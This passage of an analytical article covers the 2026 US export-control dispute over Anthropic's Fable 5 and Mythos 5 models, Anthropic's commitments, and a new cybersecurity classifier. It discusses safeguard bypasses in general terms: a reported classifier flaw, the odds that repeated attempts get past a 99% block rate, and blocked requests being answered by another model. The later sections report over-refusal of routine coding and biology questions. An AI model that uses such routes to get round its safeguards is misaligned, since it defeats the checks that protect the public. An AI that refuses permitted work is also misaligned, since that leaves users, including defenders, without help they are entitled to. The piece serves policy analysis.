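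Lutnick gave few reasons. He wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. He also wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he didn't say what the safeguards were. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

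Lutnick most likely meant the vetting of users. He can't have meant a repair to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, because Mythos 5 runs without them. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

### Who was on the list

The annex isn't public, and descriptions of it vary. Semafor reported that it covers more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) cites a source who gave Reuters a similar number and said that many were Fortune 500 companies. GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models* reports that The Wall Street Journal, which saw the letter, wrote of "dozens" of companies and partners. Anthropic called the organizations a small group of cyber defenders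 and infrastructure providers.

These accounts are mostly compatible, since a large bank or power company can be both a Fortune 500 firm and an infrastructure provider. "More than 100" is the better supported figure because two outlets reported it separately, though they may have had the same source.

Wingrove and Metz reported that, earlier in June, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing. The annex probably listed a little over half that many organisations. It's unclear how many of them were Glasswing members, because the government could have added organisations that Anthropic had never chosen.

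Nordqvist (2026) reports in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that the administration hadn't publicly explained how it chose the organisations. All of them were American, which temporarily settled the dispute over Glasswing's foreign members in the government's favour and spared officials from deciding which foreign companies to trust. But limiting access to American organisations treated a British hospital the same way as the Korean telecom company that had worried officials.

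### Why the less guarded model came back first

Amazon's researchers had reported a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, which included cybersecurity classifiers. Two weeks later, the government allowed the return of Mythos 5, which had no such classifiers, but kept blocking Fable 5.

The exemption for Anthropic's own staff, as quoted in the press, covered only Mythos 5. An Anthropic engineer on a work visa could now use the more dangerous model, but the company apparently still needed a licence to let the same engineer use Fable 5, the model that needed fixing.

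Restoring Mythos 5 before Fable 5 makes sense if officials were controlling who had access rather than the models themselves. The safety of Mythos 5 depends on who has it, and a government can check 100 American institutions. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended on the classifiers, which the two sides were still arguing about. Wingrove and Metz read the continued block as a sign that officials were wary of making the underlying technology widely available, even with Anthropic's limits. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had also started with selected partners before the public.

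In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) argues that the letter is part of a wider shift by policymakers from controlling things, such as chips and model weights, to controlling who may use a capability and for what. That usually leaves the company to decide who gets access, because only the company can see its users. In the annex, Commerce made some of those decisions itself, under a law designed for controlling things.

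This reasoning justifies bringing Mythos 5 back first, but it weakens the case for blocking it on June 12. If vetting was enough on June 26, officials could from the start have exempted the American organisations that Anthropic had already vetted, unless they learned something about those organisations in between.

### The end of the controls

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter on June 30. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reported. That same day, however, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

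On July 1, Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's website, apps and API. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon afterwards.

Wider access to Mythos 5 is harder to date, because neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have announced when all the earlier partners had the model again. Anthropic posted on July 1 that access to both models "is now restored". But in the June 30 announcement below that update, it said only that a set of US organisations had Mythos 5 back, and that it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. On July 3, Axios still described the timing for allied countries as uncertain.

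By then Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve those partners, but it was still waiting for the government's agreement. The government therefore kept informal control over the company's customer list.

### How long the outage lasted

Press accounts give three lengths for the episode, depending on where they start and stop and whether they count both end dates:

| Length | What fits it | Who uses it |
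| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 days | From the order on June 12 to its withdrawal on June 30 | Spencer Fane |
| 19 days | The same period with both end dates included, or June 12 to the return of Fable 5 on July 1 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 20 days | June 12 to July 1 with both dates included, or June 11, when Amazon warned the government, to July 1 | Axios |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* puts the period ending on June 30 at 19 days, which must include both the start and end dates. Axios calls the episode a "20-day showdown" without saying when it began.

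The controls lasted 18 days. Fable 5 customers had lost access by about 10 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12, and Bove's article reported its return around midday on July 1, so they were without it for a little over 18 days. Organisations in the annex waited two weeks for permission to use Mythos 5, and then for Anthropic to reconnect them. Other Glasswing members waited longer.

### What Anthropic promised

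Lutnick listed three commitments in the June 30 letter. Anthropic announced a longer list the same day, and said that it mixed new proposals with work it had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. The lists don't match item by item, but they overlap:

| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Closest measures in Anthropic's announcement |
| --- | --- |
| Detect and address security risks proactively | A new classifier, round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and a programme for researchers to submit bypasses of Fable 5 |
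| Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases | Early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, plus work on a voluntary industry standard |
| Tell the government about malicious activity | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before publication |

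Anthropic also offered staff for joint research and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing. It promised to join the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June 2 executive order had set up.

The most useful of these is probably early access to the safeguards. If officials can attack a model's classifiers before launch, they can raise their objections while the developer still has time to address them. The June dispute was so disruptive partly because it began after the model was on sale.

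But Anthropic's promise to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks is vague. Anthropic thought Amazon's finding was minor, so by its own assessment it might not have had to report the finding. The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could eventually fix this, if the government accepts it.

Lutnick reserved the right to impose a licence again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the requirement back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Commerce can therefore decide on its own whether Anthropic has broken commitments that the public can't read in full. Even if Anthropic keeps them all, Commerce could cite a change in "circumstances", which is broad enough to cover almost anything.

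In its announcement, Anthropic called for Congress or regulators to make the arrangement more stable by turning it into binding rules that apply equally to every leading developer.

### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved safety classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

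A 99% block rate offers less protection if someone can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing someone who triggered the classifier dozens of times. But the company doesn't say how many attempts it tested, or how well the classifier handles variations on the wording. The figure shows that Anthropic fixed the reported weakness, but it is little evidence about similar ones.

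Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Spencer Fane and Infosecurity Magazine repeat this verdict, but they got it from Anthropic, and CAISI hasn't published its tests. Still, Anthropic probably didn't invent or badly distort the verdict, since CAISI belongs to the department that had just lifted the controls and could easily have objected.

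The verdict is awkward for the government because it also covers the old safeguards. If they were already extraordinarily strong, it's harder to see why Fable 5 had to come off the market. But a US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as not good enough. Both accounts could be true, since testers can find the safeguards strong overall and still insist on a better fix for one weakness. Anthropic doesn't report the NSA's opinion.

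The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before. Anthropic replied that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to improve the classifier in the coming weeks. The biology complaints may have another cause, because Fable 5 already had biology classifiers at launch and Anthropic described the new one as a cybersecurity measure. When the model returned, the company didn't update its launch estimate of how often the classifiers would trigger.

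### A real safety gain or a costly patch

The official's account of the rejected fixes is the best evidence that the model was harder to misuse when it returned than when it went offline. Anthropic had also closed a gap in its rule against writing exploits, which is an improvement even if the exploit in Amazon's report was harmless.

According to Anthropic's tests, however, Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report, and blocked requests still go to that model. If the new classifier stops an attacker, they may still get equivalent help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards intervene. The patch makes attackers worse off only if the technique would have got more help from Fable 5 than from Opus 4.8 on harder targets, and nobody has published evidence of that.

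Anthropic also had a business reason to accept the patch, whatever it thought of the flaw. Its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials switching its models off again, could hinder its plans to go public.

Katie Moussouris, the one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report, argued against the patch in July in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She had warned in June that "fixing" the behaviour would hurt defenders, and she writes that it did, because routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense". Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so Fable 5 is the best they can get, but attackers can use foreign models or ones that anyone can download. She also thinks every US developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive guardrails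 to avoid being singled out for export controls.

Moussouris is right about the direction of the effect, as Anthropic admits, but its size is much less clear. A defender whose request is blocked still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws. For a small company checking its own code, the block may be more of a nuisance than a danger. The loss is greater for a team looking for subtle flaws, though Fable 5's original classifiers already blocked much of that work. Moussouris gives no measurements and no example of another developer that tightened its safeguards because of the order.

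Her comparison with the 1990s is also looser than she suggests. US export rules at the time led companies to ship browsers with weak encryption, which attackers could break directly. An overcautious classifier may leave an existing vulnerability undiscovered for longer, which is bad, but it doesn't create a new one. Her actual proposal is moderate. She wants developers to keep most guardrails and remove those that most often block defenders and use a lot of computing power.

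On the public evidence, the classifier looks more like a patch with substantial drawbacks than a significant gain in safety. The early testing and information sharing could prove more valuable. But Anthropic was already doing some of that work, and the June 2 executive order had asked agencies to design a voluntary system for much of the rest, so the government probably didn't need to take two models offline to get it. The main evidence that could change this assessment is the secret record of what CAISI and the NSA found wrong with Anthropic's first fixes.
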